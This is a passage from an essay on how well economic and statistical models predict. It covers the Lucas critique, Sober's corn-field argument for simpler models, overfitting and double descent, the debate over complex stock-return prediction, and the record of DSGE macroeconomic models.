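Economists who accepted that expectations matter still had to measure them. A common method was to suppose that people expect some fraction ρ of last year's inflation, and to estimate ρ from past data by regression. In the invented economy, this gives

inflation = ρ × last year's inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment).

If the regression gives ρ = 0.5 and inflation starts at zero, holding unemployment at 3 per cent gives inflation of 1 per cent, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2. In general, inflation settles at 0.5 × (5 − unemployment) / (1 − ρ). For any ρ below 1 the government seems to have a permanent trade-off, though each reduction in unemployment eventually raises inflation by more than the original line suggested.

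Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) explained that this inference is a mistake because it treats ρ as a fact about people, when ρ also depends on government policy. People who expect half of last year's inflation must have a reason. Perhaps past governments let each burst of inflation fade by half within a year, which made half the best forecast. Once a government holds unemployment at 3 per cent, inflation no longer fades. It stays near 2 per cent while people expect 1, so their forecasts are too low every year. Sooner or later they will expect all of last year's inflation. Then ρ is 1, and inflation rises by a point every year without limit.

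Olivier Blanchard's textbook *Macroeconomics* describes something like this in the United States. The estimate of ρ was near zero while inflation was not persistent, and rose to about 1 by the 1970s, after inflation had become persistent.

Lucas extended the point to the large forecasting models of the time, whose equations for consumption and investment also reflected people's responses to past policies. He accepted that such models might forecast well from one quarter to the next, but denied that this was any evidence of their ability to compare policies. He argued that economists needed a *structural model* for that, one whose parameters describe causes that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's tastes and firms' technology.

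This complaint is more precise than the claim that unrealistic models predict well only by accident. An instrumentalist can fully accept the complaint, because it concerns which predictions a model's good record supports. It also doesn't guarantee that the alternative will work, since an economist who calls a parameter structural may be wrong.

### How much it matters in practice

Several economists have tried to determine whether the parameters of an ordinary model change much when policy changes. They usually look for a date at which policy changed and then check whether the model's parameters changed too.

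Neil Ericsson and John Irons, in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), searched the large literature citing Lucas and found virtually no evidence that his critique had mattered in an actual case. Most papers cited it as a reason to distrust a model without testing whether it applied. This is a fair complaint about the literature, but Jesper Lindé showed in 2001 that tests of the kind Ericsson and Irons relied on often fail to detect that the critique applies in samples of realistic length. He used simulated economies in which Lucas's argument was true by construction.

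Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) compared the stability of two kinds of model across changes in American monetary policy. In *backward-looking* models, people's behaviour depends on past inflation and output, as in the equation with ρ. In *forward-looking* models, people respond to what they expect to happen, which is meant to protect the parameters from Lucas's objection. Some of the forward-looking models were less stable than the backward-looking ones. It is realistic to assume that people look ahead, but the modellers had evidently described badly how they do so.

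Tabor, in *Fixed Models in a Changing World*, notes that researchers who test the Phillips curve for breaks often find several, and that its slope differs between periods of high inflation, falling inflation and credible inflation targets. Tabor thinks economists too often assume that parameters are constant over a long sample and then invent explanations for the errors that result.

In 2005 Glenn Rudebusch tried to reconcile stable equations with evidence that the Federal Reserve had changed its behaviour. He took forward-looking models with plausible parameters, changed their policy rule by about as much as the real one had changed, and fitted a backward-looking equation to the results. The equation's parameters moved only a little. Lucas could therefore be right in principle that such parameters change with policy, even if the change is too small to detect in a few decades of data.

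A change in ρ too small to detect can still matter a great deal to a government. If ρ rose from 0.7 to 0.8, nobody could be confident from thirty years of data that it had changed, because the margin of error on an estimate of ρ in a simple regression of this kind is about 0.13. But in the invented economy, the long-run inflation rate at 3 per cent unemployment would rise from 3.3 to 5 per cent.

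## Extra parameters in two corn fields, an oil reservoir and stock returns

Thirty years of data from the invented economy were not enough to tell whether ρ was 0.7 or 0.8. When the data contain so little information about a parameter, a forecaster may predict better by leaving it out, even if it certainly matters. In *Instrumentalism Revisited*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1999) based the most rigorous defence of instrumentalism on this fact. He accepted that theories are true or false, and asked whether scientists choose between them for their truth or for the accuracy of their predictions.

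### Two fields of corn

Suppose a farmer wants to predict the heights of corn plants in two fields. One model assumes that both fields have the same mean height, so the farmer estimates one mean. Another lets the means differ, so the farmer estimates two. The assumption of equal means is certainly false, because no two fields have the same mean height to a thousand decimal places. But when scientists measure a few plants from each field and find only a small difference, they normally don't reject that assumption. Sober argued that this would be crazy if they wanted only the truth, but makes sense if they want accurate predictions.

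His own figures don't suit the argument, because he imagined samples of ten plants that average 60 and 62 inches with a variance of one inch, which makes the difference much too large to put down to chance. The argument works if the plants vary more. Suppose the true means are 60 and 62 inches, heights within each field have a standard deviation σ of 5 inches, and the farmer measures n = 10 plants in each.

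If the farmer predicts each field's mean from its own sample, the expected squared error per field is σ²/n, or 2.5. If the farmer uses the average of all 20 plants for both fields, the error from chance is only σ²/(2n), or 1.25. But the expected value of that average is 61 inches, an inch off each field's true mean, which adds 1. The total is 2.25, so the false model predicts better than the true one.

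If *d* is the true difference between the means, the model with a single mean wins whenever

σ²/(2n) + d²/4 < σ²/n, which simplifies to d < √2 × σ/√n.

Here the limit is 2.24 inches. Sober cites a rule by Branden Fitelson that uses 1.349 instead of √2, which lowers the limit to 2.13 inches. Fitelson may have worked with median errors rather than squared ones, since a normally distributed error is smaller than 0.674 standard deviations half the time, and 1.349 is twice that. Larger samples lower the limit. With 50 plants from each field, it is one inch, and the true model predicts better.

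With ten plants, the true model *overfits*. It always fits the sample at least as well as the false model, but part of what it fits is chance variation, such as a few unusually tall plants, which will differ in the next sample. Sober compares the farmer's choice with catching a bus to a friend's house. One of the ten low-numbered buses stops at the door, but the passenger doesn't know which, and the other nine go far away. Every high-numbered bus stops nearby, but none stops at the door. A passenger who wants to get as close as possible should take a high-numbered bus.

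The farmer doesn't know *d*, and so cannot apply the rule directly. In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate from the sample alone which model will predict better. The *log-likelihood* of a model is the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting version gives to the data. Akaike's criterion subtracts the number of parameters, k:

estimated accuracy = log-likelihood − k.

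A single field shows why the penalty is needed. The squared distances of ten plants from the true mean add up to 10σ², or 250, on average. Their squared distances from their own sample average add up to only 225, because that average lies in the middle of those plants. If the farmer measures ten new plants from the same field, their squared distances from the old average add up to 275, because the old average is slightly wrong. The old data therefore understate the model's squared error on new plants by 50. When heights are normally distributed, the log-likelihood falls by one for every 2σ² of squared distance, which is also 50. Each estimated parameter therefore inflates the log-likelihood by about one unit.

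If the farmer knows σ and the two sample means differ by D inches, estimating a separate mean for each field raises the log-likelihood by nD²/(4σ²). For a difference of 2 inches this is 0.4, less than the penalty of 1 for the extra parameter, so the farmer should use one mean. Two means would be justified only if the difference were more than 3.16 inches. With 1,000 plants from each field, a 2-inch difference would raise the log-likelihood by 40, and the farmer should use two means.

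A realist could reply that scientists take "equal" to mean "nearly equal", which may well be true. Sober answers that if "nearly equal" means within a ten-billionth of an inch, the assumption is still false. If it means within 2 inches, scientists should not reject it when two large samples differ by one inch, but they do. A realist can also point out that no prediction beats the true means of 60 and 62. Sober agrees, but the farmer doesn't know these numbers and can only choose between ways of estimating them. Sober does not fully accept instrumentalism, since scientists also believe, with good reason, that the fields differ. He concludes that they may want both truth and accuracy.

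This is a strong argument for leaving out a small effect that the data cannot measure well. It is a much weaker argument for assuming that managers calculate marginal cost, because a false account of managers need not have fewer parameters than a true one. The equal-means model does not succeed by accident, because the difference between the fields is small compared with the chance variation in a sample of ten, and will still be small next week.

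The argument applies only to new data from the same source as the old. Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model will predict such data, and Sober defines accuracy in terms of further samples from the same population. Suppose the farmer fertilises one field, which adds 8 inches to its mean. If it is the field with taller plants, the expected squared error per field is 42.25 for the one-mean model and 34.5 for the two-mean model. If it is the field with shorter plants, the errors are 26.25 and 34.5. The choice of model made a difference of 0.25 before the fertiliser and makes a difference of about 8 after it. Which model does better depends on which field the farmer fertilises, and the sample contains no information about that.

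### A proxy that stops working

A parameter can be well worth its penalty and still do harm later. Suppose that an ice-cream seller's daily takings y depend on the number of passers-by, x, and the temperature, z:

y = 2x + 3z.

Each variable is a departure from its own average, z has a variance of one, and x is unrelated to everything else. The seller has counted the passers-by but not recorded the temperature. The formula y = 2x is then wrong by 3z, a typical error of 3. (The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error.)

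The seller then notices that the takings of the drinks stall next door, w, help to predict the ice-cream takings. People buy cold drinks in hot weather, and on a suitable scale w has equalled the temperature, z, every day. The new formula, y = 2x + 3w, fits the past perfectly and scores much better on Akaike's criterion than the old one. But a formula with z in place of w would get the same score, because w and z were the same numbers.

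If a newsagent replaces the drinks stall, the takings next door vary as much as before but no longer depend on the weather. The formula's error is 3z − 3w, the difference between two unrelated quantities that each have a typical size of 3, so its typical size is √18, or 4.2. The seller would have predicted better by ignoring the neighbour's takings, which would have given a typical error of 3. More generally, if the correlation between w and z falls from 1 to c, the formula's typical error is 3 × √(2 − 2c).

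| Correlation of w with z after the change | Error without w or z | Error with w | Error with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 4.2 | 0 |

The proxy does net harm whenever its correlation with the cause falls below 0.5, whatever the size of the effect. If the proxy was never perfectly correlated with the cause, the seller loses less by trusting it. With an old correlation of 0.8, a regression would give w a coefficient of 2.4 instead of 3, and w would do net harm only if the correlation fell below 0.4.

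The critics are right that an extra parameter can restore a model's accuracy and then make it fail worse, but whether this happens depends on what the parameter measures. Temperature affects ice cream sales whoever rents the stall next door, so a formula that included it would have lost no accuracy. The seller could not have seen the danger of using the neighbour's takings in past records, because w and z had always moved together. Someone who asked why those takings predicted the seller's own could have seen it at once. Last year's inflation was a similar proxy when economists used it to stand for expected inflation, which is why Lucas's critique applied to it.

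### An oil field with known equations

Models can also forecast badly when nothing in the world has changed. Carter, Ballester and colleagues (2006), in *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value*, questioned the common assumption that a model must have some predictive power once engineers have *calibrated* it, or adjusted its parameters until it reproduces past measurements.

Scientific American's *Why Economic Models Are Always Wrong* describes an experiment by Jonathan Carter, who wanted to know how much harm small flaws do in a model of an oil field. For comparison he needed a model with no flaws, so he invented an oil field that his model described perfectly by definition. He ran the model to produce three years of data, threw away the parameters he had used, and calibrated the model to the data by standard methods. He expected to get the same parameters back, but many different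 sets of parameters fitted the three years, and the calibrated model's forecasts were terrible. Introducing tiny flaws into the model or the data made the forecasts far worse.

For a simpler example, suppose a company pumps 20 million barrels a year from a field that holds either 100 million barrels or a billion. The first three years of production records are the same in both cases, so a model with either number fits them perfectly. But the smaller field is dry in the sixth year. The field's size therefore determines the forecast even though it has no effect on the calibration data.

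Engineers have met the same problem in other invented reservoirs. In *Analysis of history matching and production forecast using a theoretical reservoir model* (Maschio, 2016), three groups of calibrated models matched the past data from the wells equally well. One group's forecasts of water production included the true outcome, another group's differed considerably from it, and the third group's were completely different.

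Akaike's criterion doesn't help here, because the rival sets of parameters belong to the same model and fit about equally well. The case is also awkward for both sides of the dispute about realism. Instrumentalists cannot treat a good fit to the past as a good record of prediction, since Carter's model had no such record when it made its first forecast. Realists have to accept that a model with exactly the right equations can forecast badly when its parameters come only from calibration. The company in the simpler case needs to find out how much oil there is, perhaps by drilling more wells, rather than improve its equations.

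Paul Wilmott, a mathematician who works on finance, told Scientific American that financial modellers routinely recalibrate their models when the predictions turn out badly. "When you have to keep recalibrating a model, something is wrong with it," he said. The complaint applies to a number that the model treats as constant, such as the volatility in an option-pricing formula, which traders replace with a fitted curve. It is too strong as a general rule, since weather forecasters rightly update their models every day with the latest temperatures, which are expected to change.

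### More parameters than data

Models with more parameters than data points can fit their data exactly and still predict new cases well, although the corn fields and the oil field both suggest that a forecaster should keep parameters few. The models behind image recognition and chatbots have enormous numbers of parameters. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that, as modellers add parameters, the error on new data typically rises at first and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. In one illustration, researchers generated data from a polynomial of degree 3 and fitted polynomials of several degrees to it. Degree 3 predicted well and degree 20 badly, but degree 1,000 predicted about as well as degree 3.

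When there are more parameters than data points, infinitely many settings fit the data exactly, and common fitting methods pick one in which the parameters are small. Suppose a single observation is pure noise, and a model fits it exactly by spreading it evenly over many unrelated variables. Fitting the noise then shifts a typical new prediction by about a tenth of the noise's size with 100 variables, and by about a hundredth with 10,000.

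The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of a model's flexibility. Dubova and colleagues distinguish parsimony *by components*, having few causes or variables, from parsimony *by constraints*, being able to fit only a few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and electrons, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious only by constraints. A simple model has an advantage if its simplifying assumptions are reliable. For example, it is reasonable to assume that an untested drug does nothing if most drugs do nothing, but not that aspirin has no side effects, because aspirin is known to act on the body. Dubova and colleagues leave open how well models with very many parameters generalise to entirely new settings.

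Financial economists have since argued over an extreme case. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) argued that simple models severely understate how predictable the stock market is, and that models with more parameters than observations predict it better. They tried to predict each month's *excess return* on American shares, the return above that on a safe investment. They turned 15 variables, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices, into as many as 12,000 by taking sines and cosines of random combinations, then fitted a regression to only the previous twelve months. An investor who bought more shares when the forecast was high and fewer when it was low would have earned significantly more than the risk of holding shares explains. In an earlier version, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2021) credited this largely to a "remarkable ability to predict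 recessions".

### What the 12,000 variables were doing

This result was surprising because the ratio of dividends to prices changes slowly and monthly returns are very noisy, so most economists thought it took decades of data to learn anything from such variables. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) concluded that the regression had learned nothing from its twelve months of data.

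His argument is easiest to follow with a single past month. If the return that month was r, the regression with a very large number of sines and cosines gives approximately the forecast

r × exp(−2d²),

where d is the distance between the 15 original variables then and now. If the variables have not changed, the forecast is simply r. At a distance of 0.5 it is 61 per cent of r, and at a distance of 1 it is 14 per cent. With twelve past months, the forecast is a weighted average of twelve returns, and the weights depend on how similar each month was to the present.

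With a century of data, this would be a sensible way to find past months that resembled the present one and average what happened next. But in a window of twelve months, the most similar month is nearly always the latest, because the variables change slowly. The forecast therefore gives most weight to recent returns, which amounts to the old *momentum* strategy of buying after prices have risen. When the variables are volatile, every past month looks less similar, so the weights shrink and the investor holds fewer shares. Nagel thinks the method therefore only appears to predict recessions, and that the investor escapes them because volatility has risen.

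He tested the explanation in three ways, using the *information ratio*, which divides the return that market risk does not explain by the volatility of that return.

- He wrote down a simple rule. It multiplies the latest monthly return by 12/78, the one before by 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, adds them up, and divides by the variance of the 15 variables. Its information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the regression with 12,000 variables. Once he allowed for the returns to the simple rule, about two-thirds of the regression's unexplained return disappeared, and the rest was statistically insignificant.
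- He altered the market's returns so that they tended to reverse instead of continuing in the same direction. The regression went on betting on momentum and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19.
- He altered the 15 variables by flipping the signs of their monthly shocks at random. This removed much of what they could reveal about returns, but kept them as slow-moving and as volatile as before. The information ratio hardly fell, from 0.26 to 0.23.

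Nagel called the strategy's good results in historical data "merely coincidental". This case fits the critics' charge better than any so far, because the regression would have produced much the same bets in a market where they lost money. Momentum in American share prices could still have had an underlying cause that kept the strategy profitable, but almost all of the gains came before the 1970s.

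Nagel reports that Jonathan Berk objected to the published performance figures because they were averages over 1,000 random draws of the variables, and no single investor could have earned that average. Daniel Buncic found that averaging the forecasts before measuring performance removed the advantage of complexity.

### The defence, and a plain average

Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms "have little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings" of the original work. According to Nagel, they answered Buncic by arguing that an average of many simple models is effectively a complex model. This seems fair, but it makes it harder to test whether complexity helps, because a successful simple method may count as complex.

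*Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of Korean seminar slides, sums up their answers to Nagel. They called his simple rule a kind of *distillation*, a compressed copy of the complex model. They also thought it natural for the model to miss the pattern when he changed the returns but not the predictors. Neither answer seems sufficient to me. Distillation would count in the complex model's favour if the rule had first come from that model, but investors knew about momentum long before. And if the model had merely missed the reversals, it should have earned nothing, but it lost money because its bets were in the wrong direction.

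In their own test, the defenders replaced the 15 variables with artificial ones that changed just as slowly. The model no longer succeeded, which suggested that the real variables did contain information. Nagel replied that these artificial variables had constant volatility, which removed one of the two things his explanation depends on. When he used artificial variables that kept the changes in volatility, the model still succeeded.

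Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, compared the complex models with an even simpler forecast, that next month's return will equal the average return over the past window. They found the double descent. The error on new data was highest when the number of variables was close to the number of months and fell steadily beyond that, but it never fell below the error of the average. They also proved that if the variables contain no information about returns, the best a modeller can do is penalise their coefficients so heavily that only the average is left.

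Guo and colleagues therefore count parameters by *effective degrees of freedom*, which measure how strongly a model's fitted values respond to the data. A regression on 15 variables with no penalty has 16, one for each variable and one for the average. A regression on 1,000 variables with a sufficiently heavy penalty has about one, because its predictions are all close to the average.

Guo and colleagues trace the original success to how the model was set up. Malamud and colleagues had left out the constant term, which would normally capture the average return, and had not subtracted the means of their variables, so the forecasts picked up the average return indirectly. When Guo and colleagues subtracted the means, the forecasting power vanished. When they included a constant term, the forecasts followed the past average, which did well before 1975 and badly afterwards. This account overlaps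 with Nagel's, since an average of the last twelve months' returns is a rough momentum strategy.

The past average plays the same role here as the farmer's single mean. Few economists believe the expected return on shares is exactly the same every month, and a model that lets it vary is nearer the truth. But the variation is so small compared with the noise that the false model, with a constant expected return, predicts at least as well. Sober's argument favours the simpler model in this case.

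Complex models may still be useful in finance. Nagel himself sees good reason to expect models with many variables to beat artificially sparse ones, provided the modeller keeps the coefficients under control and has enough data. He thinks one study of individual shares may have found a real pattern, because its complex model did much better with 360 months of data than with twelve. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) argues that a model can be complex in some respects and sparse in others.

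But more months of data also bring in older market conditions. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides a forecast's error into three parts: error from a model too simple to describe the market, error from estimating its parameters with limited data, and error from data that no longer describe the present. A complex model reduces the first but needs a long history to control the second, and a long history increases the third. A simple model fitted to recent months can therefore beat a complex model fitted to the full history, especially just after conditions change.

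Capponi and colleagues designed a procedure that chooses the model and the length of history together, and tested it on 17 groups of American shares from 1990 to 2016. They measured accuracy by R² relative to a forecast of zero, because an average of past returns is so noisy that it often predicts worse than zero does. Overall, their procedure scored 0.049, 14 per cent better than the best fixed length of history. During the 1990 recession it scored 0.027, while the shortest fixed history scored 0.009 and the medium and long ones did worse than a forecast of zero.

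## Macroeconomic forecasting models with added shocks

A central bank that forecasts output and inflation gets only four observations a year, so a few decades of data contain fewer than 200. Many central banks supplement this limited data with economic theory, using a *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model. The model is dynamic because households and firms plan ahead, and stochastic because random events, called *shocks*, disrupt their plans. General equilibrium means that prices, wages and interest rates must make everyone's plans compatible in all markets at once.

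The modeller works out how a household would spend, save and work to get the most satisfaction over an endless life, and how a firm would maximise its profit. The central bank follows a rule, such as raising interest rates when inflation is high. Higher rates lead households to postpone spending, so firms sell less and raise their prices more slowly. Economists know that households don't live for ever, and make such assumptions mainly to meet Lucas's critique.

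The first models of this kind fitted the data poorly. In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built one in which random changes in productivity drove booms and recessions. Faust and Gupta credit it with matching a few simple features of the data, and say economists spent the next twenty years adding complexity. In a model with a single source of randomness, past and present output determine consumption and hours of work exactly, so one quarter that breaks the relation refutes the model. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2006), in *How Good Is What You've Got?*, note that many DSGE models place very strong restrictions on the data and do worse than less restrictive alternatives.

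### Seven shocks for seven series

The model that changed economists' minds appeared in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (2007), by the central bank economists Smets and Wouters. They fitted it to seven US data series from 1966 to 2004: output, consumption, investment, hours, wages, prices and the interest rate.

They used several *frictions*, features that slow the economy's response. In any quarter only a random fraction of firms and unions can choose a new price or wage. The rest adjust theirs partly in line with past inflation, which economists call *indexation*. Households form habits, so they change their spending gradually. Firms pay extra when they change their rate of investment, can run their equipment harder at a cost, and have fixed costs of production.

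The model also has seven shocks, the same number as the data series. Part of each shock carries over from one quarter to the next, and the last column gives the estimated fraction.

| Shock | What it changes in the model | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Output from given capital and labour | 0.95 |
| Investment technology | New capital from a given amount of investment | 0.71 |
| Risk premium | Gap between the central bank's rate and the return on households' assets | 0.22 |
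| Exogenous spending | Government spending and net exports | 0.97 |
| Price mark-up | Margin of prices over costs | 0.89 |
| Wage mark-up | Margin of wages over the value of workers' time | 0.96 |
| Monetary policy | Departures from the central bank's rule | 0.15 |

After a year, 81 per cent of a productivity shock remains, but almost none of a shock to the risk premium.

To find out which frictions mattered, Smets and Wouters weakened or removed them one at a time and compared the models by a score, the logarithm of the average probability a model gives the data across plausible parameter values. Like Akaike's criterion, it penalises parameters that add too little to the fit. Nearly removing the cost of changing investment lowered the score by 161, and making prices flexible lowered it by 52. Removing the indexation of prices improved it by 5.

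When investment became easy to adjust, the persistence of the investment shock also rose from 0.71 to 0.99, and that of the risk premium shock from about 0.2 to 0.9. The shocks accounted for what the model's households and firms no longer explained.

Smets and Wouters compared their forecasts with those of a *vector autoregression*, or VAR, which predicts each of the seven series from recent values of all of them and uses almost no economic theory. With four quarters of past values, a VAR has 203 coefficients, whereas the DSGE model has 36 estimated parameters, including those of the shocks. A *Bayesian* VAR reduces the problem of estimating so many coefficients by pulling them towards simple values chosen beforehand. The table shows the percentage by which the typical forecast error was smaller than that of the simplest VAR. The forecasts cover 1990 to 2004, and the models were fitted only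 to earlier data.

| Quarters ahead | Output, Bayesian VAR | Output, DSGE | Inflation, Bayesian VAR | Inflation, DSGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| 4 | −7 | 20 | 31 | 46 |
| 12 | −16 | 32 | 38 | 74 |

The DSGE model predicted interest rates less accurately than the simplest VAR one or two quarters ahead, but it was clearly more accurate at longer horizons. Sober's argument about the corn fields partly explains this. The theory's restrictions are false, but they save the modeller from estimating 203 coefficients from 156 quarters of data.

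### What the shocks stand for

Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan (2008), in *New Keynesian Models*, set two conditions for a shock in a model meant to guide policy. It must not change when the policy does, and economists must know whether it is good, so that policy should accommodate it, or bad, so that policy should offset it. They argued that four of the seven shocks in the Smets–Wouters model fail: the shocks to wage mark-ups, price mark-ups, the risk premium and exogenous spending. These four account for 44 per cent of the variance of the model's forecast errors for output ten quarters ahead, 69 per cent for hours and 87 per cent for inflation.

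The wage mark-up is their main example. Suppose the wage is 30 dollars an hour and an hour of free time used to be worth 20 dollars to a typical worker. Unions may have pushed the wage 50 per cent above that value, or workers may have come to value their time at 30 dollars. Economists observe wages, hours and spending, which are the same in both cases. In the first case the government should curb the unions' power. In the second it should do nothing, because people are working as much as they want to.

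Neither story is easy to believe as an account of recessions. When Chari and colleagues estimated a version driven mostly by changes in tastes for leisure, *potential output*, the level the economy would reach without market imperfections, fell along with actual output during the recessions of the early 1980s. On this reading, workers chose to work less, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, should have raised interest rates even more. Smets and Wouters had defined the shock as changes in how easily firms can replace one type of worker with another. Taken literally, this definition implies a wage mark-up that averages 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2,587 per cent.

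The other shocks have similar problems. The variance of the exogenous spending shock is 3.5 times that of measured government spending, and the shock includes net exports, which monetary policy surely affects. Chari and colleagues also objected to indexation, because records from individual shops do not show prices rising with past inflation. Indexation matters a great deal for policy, because the model implies that bringing inflation down abruptly does severe economic damage with it and very little without it.

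In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, Romer (2016) mocked the shocks by renaming them after discredited substances and imaginary creatures, such as a gremlin that changes prices and a troll that changes wages. When critics call the shocks imaginary, he wrote, economists commonly reply with Friedman's claim that more significant theories generally have more unrealistic assumptions. His main evidence was the period after August 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised the inflation-adjusted interest rate from about zero to about 5 per cent. Two recessions followed and inflation fell. Romer thought it absurd that Smets and Wouters nonetheless attributed only a small fraction of the changes in output and inflation to monetary policy shocks.

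Romer was partly unfair here. A monetary policy shock in the model is a departure from the central bank's usual rule, so a small role for such shocks does not mean that interest rates are unimportant. Smets and Wouters also found that these shocks dominated the recession of the early 1980s. Romer's stronger objection is that modellers' assumptions about some parameters largely determine the estimates of others.

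Shalizi and Daniel McDonald (2022) tested this by simulation in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, as Carter did with his oil field. Even centuries of simulated data from the Smets–Wouters model were not enough to recover its parameters well. They then shuffled the real series, so that the model received, say, hours worked in place of inflation. The fit often got only slightly worse and in many cases improved. A model that fits mislabelled data about as well as correctly labelled data gives little reason to believe its equations for inflation.

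Defenders of DSGE models can reasonably reply to some of this that every forecasting equation leaves errors, and that a VAR has as many unexplained disturbances as a DSGE model but doesn't try to name them. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt argued in 2018 that central bankers cannot experiment on real economies and therefore need models to experiment on. A VAR alone cannot show what would happen under a rule that no central bank has followed. According to Edge and Gürkaynak's article on the policy site VoxEU, economists also took DSGE models' competitive forecasts as evidence that the models captured how the economy moves. But this defence works only if models that forecast well also give good policy advice.

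### A perfect fit and the wrong answer

Narayana Kocherlakota, then at the University of Minnesota, challenged that link in 2007 using an artificial economy in which he knew the right answer. He asked how much output changes when the government changes a tax on work, which depends on how strongly hours worked respond to take-home pay.

Suppose a 1 per cent rise in take-home pay causes people to work 0.5 per cent more hours. People's willingness to work also varies from year to year, and the government happens to raise taxes when they are less willing. Hours therefore fall in high-tax years for two reasons, and in the yearly data they change by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent change in take-home pay. The economy also switches between two states that everyone can observe, and the average tax differs between them.

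A *flexible* model has separate shocks to productivity, taxes and willingness to work, and assumes that they are unrelated. It reproduces every average, variance and correlation in the data exactly. But because it assumes that taxes and willingness to work are unrelated, it attributes the whole response to taxes and estimates it at 1 per cent, twice the true value.

A *sparse* model assumes that willingness to work never changes. It also has no random variation within either state, so any year's data refute it. It estimates how hours respond to take-home pay by comparing the two states' averages. If take-home pay is 10 per cent higher in one state and people are equally willing to work in both, hours are 5 per cent higher there and the estimate is 0.5, which is exactly right. If people are slightly more willing to work in the low-tax state, hours may be 6 per cent higher and the estimate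 0.6. A tax cut that raises take-home pay by 4 per cent raises hours by 2 per cent. The flexible model predicts a rise of 4 per cent, and the sparse one predicts 2 or 2.4 per cent.

The sparse model could give the worse answer if willingness to work differed greatly between the two states. Each model rests on an assumption that the data cannot test, and a better fit does not show that a model's assumption is nearer the truth. Kocherlakota went further and argued that we should expect a better fit to bring worse answers, because modellers usually improve the fit by adding shocks they know little about. His example shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. He recommended dropping the untestable assumption, admitting that the data then allow a range of answers, and narrowing the range with evidence from elsewhere, such as studies of individual workers.

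### Drifting parameters and quiet years

The parameters of a structural model are supposed to stay constant. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, let some of them drift in a model fitted to 184 quarters of American data. The Federal Reserve's estimated response to inflation was only a little above 1 until the early 1970s and briefly reached 6 in the early 1980s. This change is unsurprising because the parameter describes policy. It is more awkward that the price-setting parameters also changed, with firms keeping their prices unchanged for less time when inflation was high and for longer when it was low.

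The likely reason is that firms reset prices when it is worthwhile, so the chance that a firm can choose a new price in a given quarter is a proxy for the conditions firms face. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez warned that their estimates were imprecise and that they had let only a few parameters vary at a time. They had also assumed that the size of the shocks stayed constant, and a change in that size could look like drift in the parameters. But Smets and Wouters found something similar when they split their sample. The average time between price choices rose from about 2.2 quarters in 1966–79 to 3.7 in 1984–2004.

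Most of the later period was calm, which also affects the forecast comparison. Edge and Gurkaynak (2011), in *How Useful are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts*, found that a standard DSGE model forecast inflation and growth very poorly in absolute terms in those years. Statistical models and professional forecasters did just as poorly, so the DSGE model could forecast as well as they did without being much use.

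Poor inflation forecasts need not count against the DSGE model. If a central bank offsets every movement in inflation that it can foresee, only unforeseeable movements remain, just as a good thermostat leaves no predictable changes in room temperature. The DSGE model implies this, but a wrong model can imply it too. Edge and Gürkaynak therefore argued that forecasts from the calm years are a poor way to judge models. The success that Smets and Wouters reported was real, but some of it probably came from steady policy, which made it hard to beat a forecast that the economy would return to normal.

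### The crisis of 2008 and the disinflation that did not come

In June 2008 most Federal Reserve policymakers projected that unemployment would be between 5.3 and 5.8 per cent at the end of 2009, but it was about 10 per cent. The Smets–Wouters model had no banks, and its data included no measure of the cost of credit to risky borrowers. Its nearest equivalent to a financial crisis was a shock to the risk premium. The estimated persistence of this shock was 0.22, so about 95 per cent of it disappears within half a year. The effects on spending last longer, but a forecaster who trusted this estimate would have expected the trouble in the credit markets to pass quickly.

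Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide later showed that a DSGE model with financial frictions, of a kind available before the crisis, would have done much better. They fitted it to data up to the third quarter of 2008 and then added the fourth quarter's jump in borrowing costs. It predicted a sharp contraction and a modest, lasting fall in inflation. This is good evidence that the missing cause was credit. But the model did not predict the jump, and economists chose the model after they knew what kind of crisis it was.

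Inflation then fell less than older Phillips curves implied, which economists call the *missing disinflation*. The table below applies the equation that did fairly well in the 1970s, last year's inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment), to *core* consumer price inflation, which excludes food and energy. The last column shows a repair that a forecaster might have made in 2013. In this version, expected inflation is fixed at 2 per cent whatever happened last year, and the coefficient on unemployment is cut to 0.15, a number chosen to fit 2009 to 2012.

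| Year | Unemployment | Core inflation | Old equation | Repaired equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2010 | 9.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.3 |
| 2011 | 8.9 | 1.7 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2012 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 2.2 |

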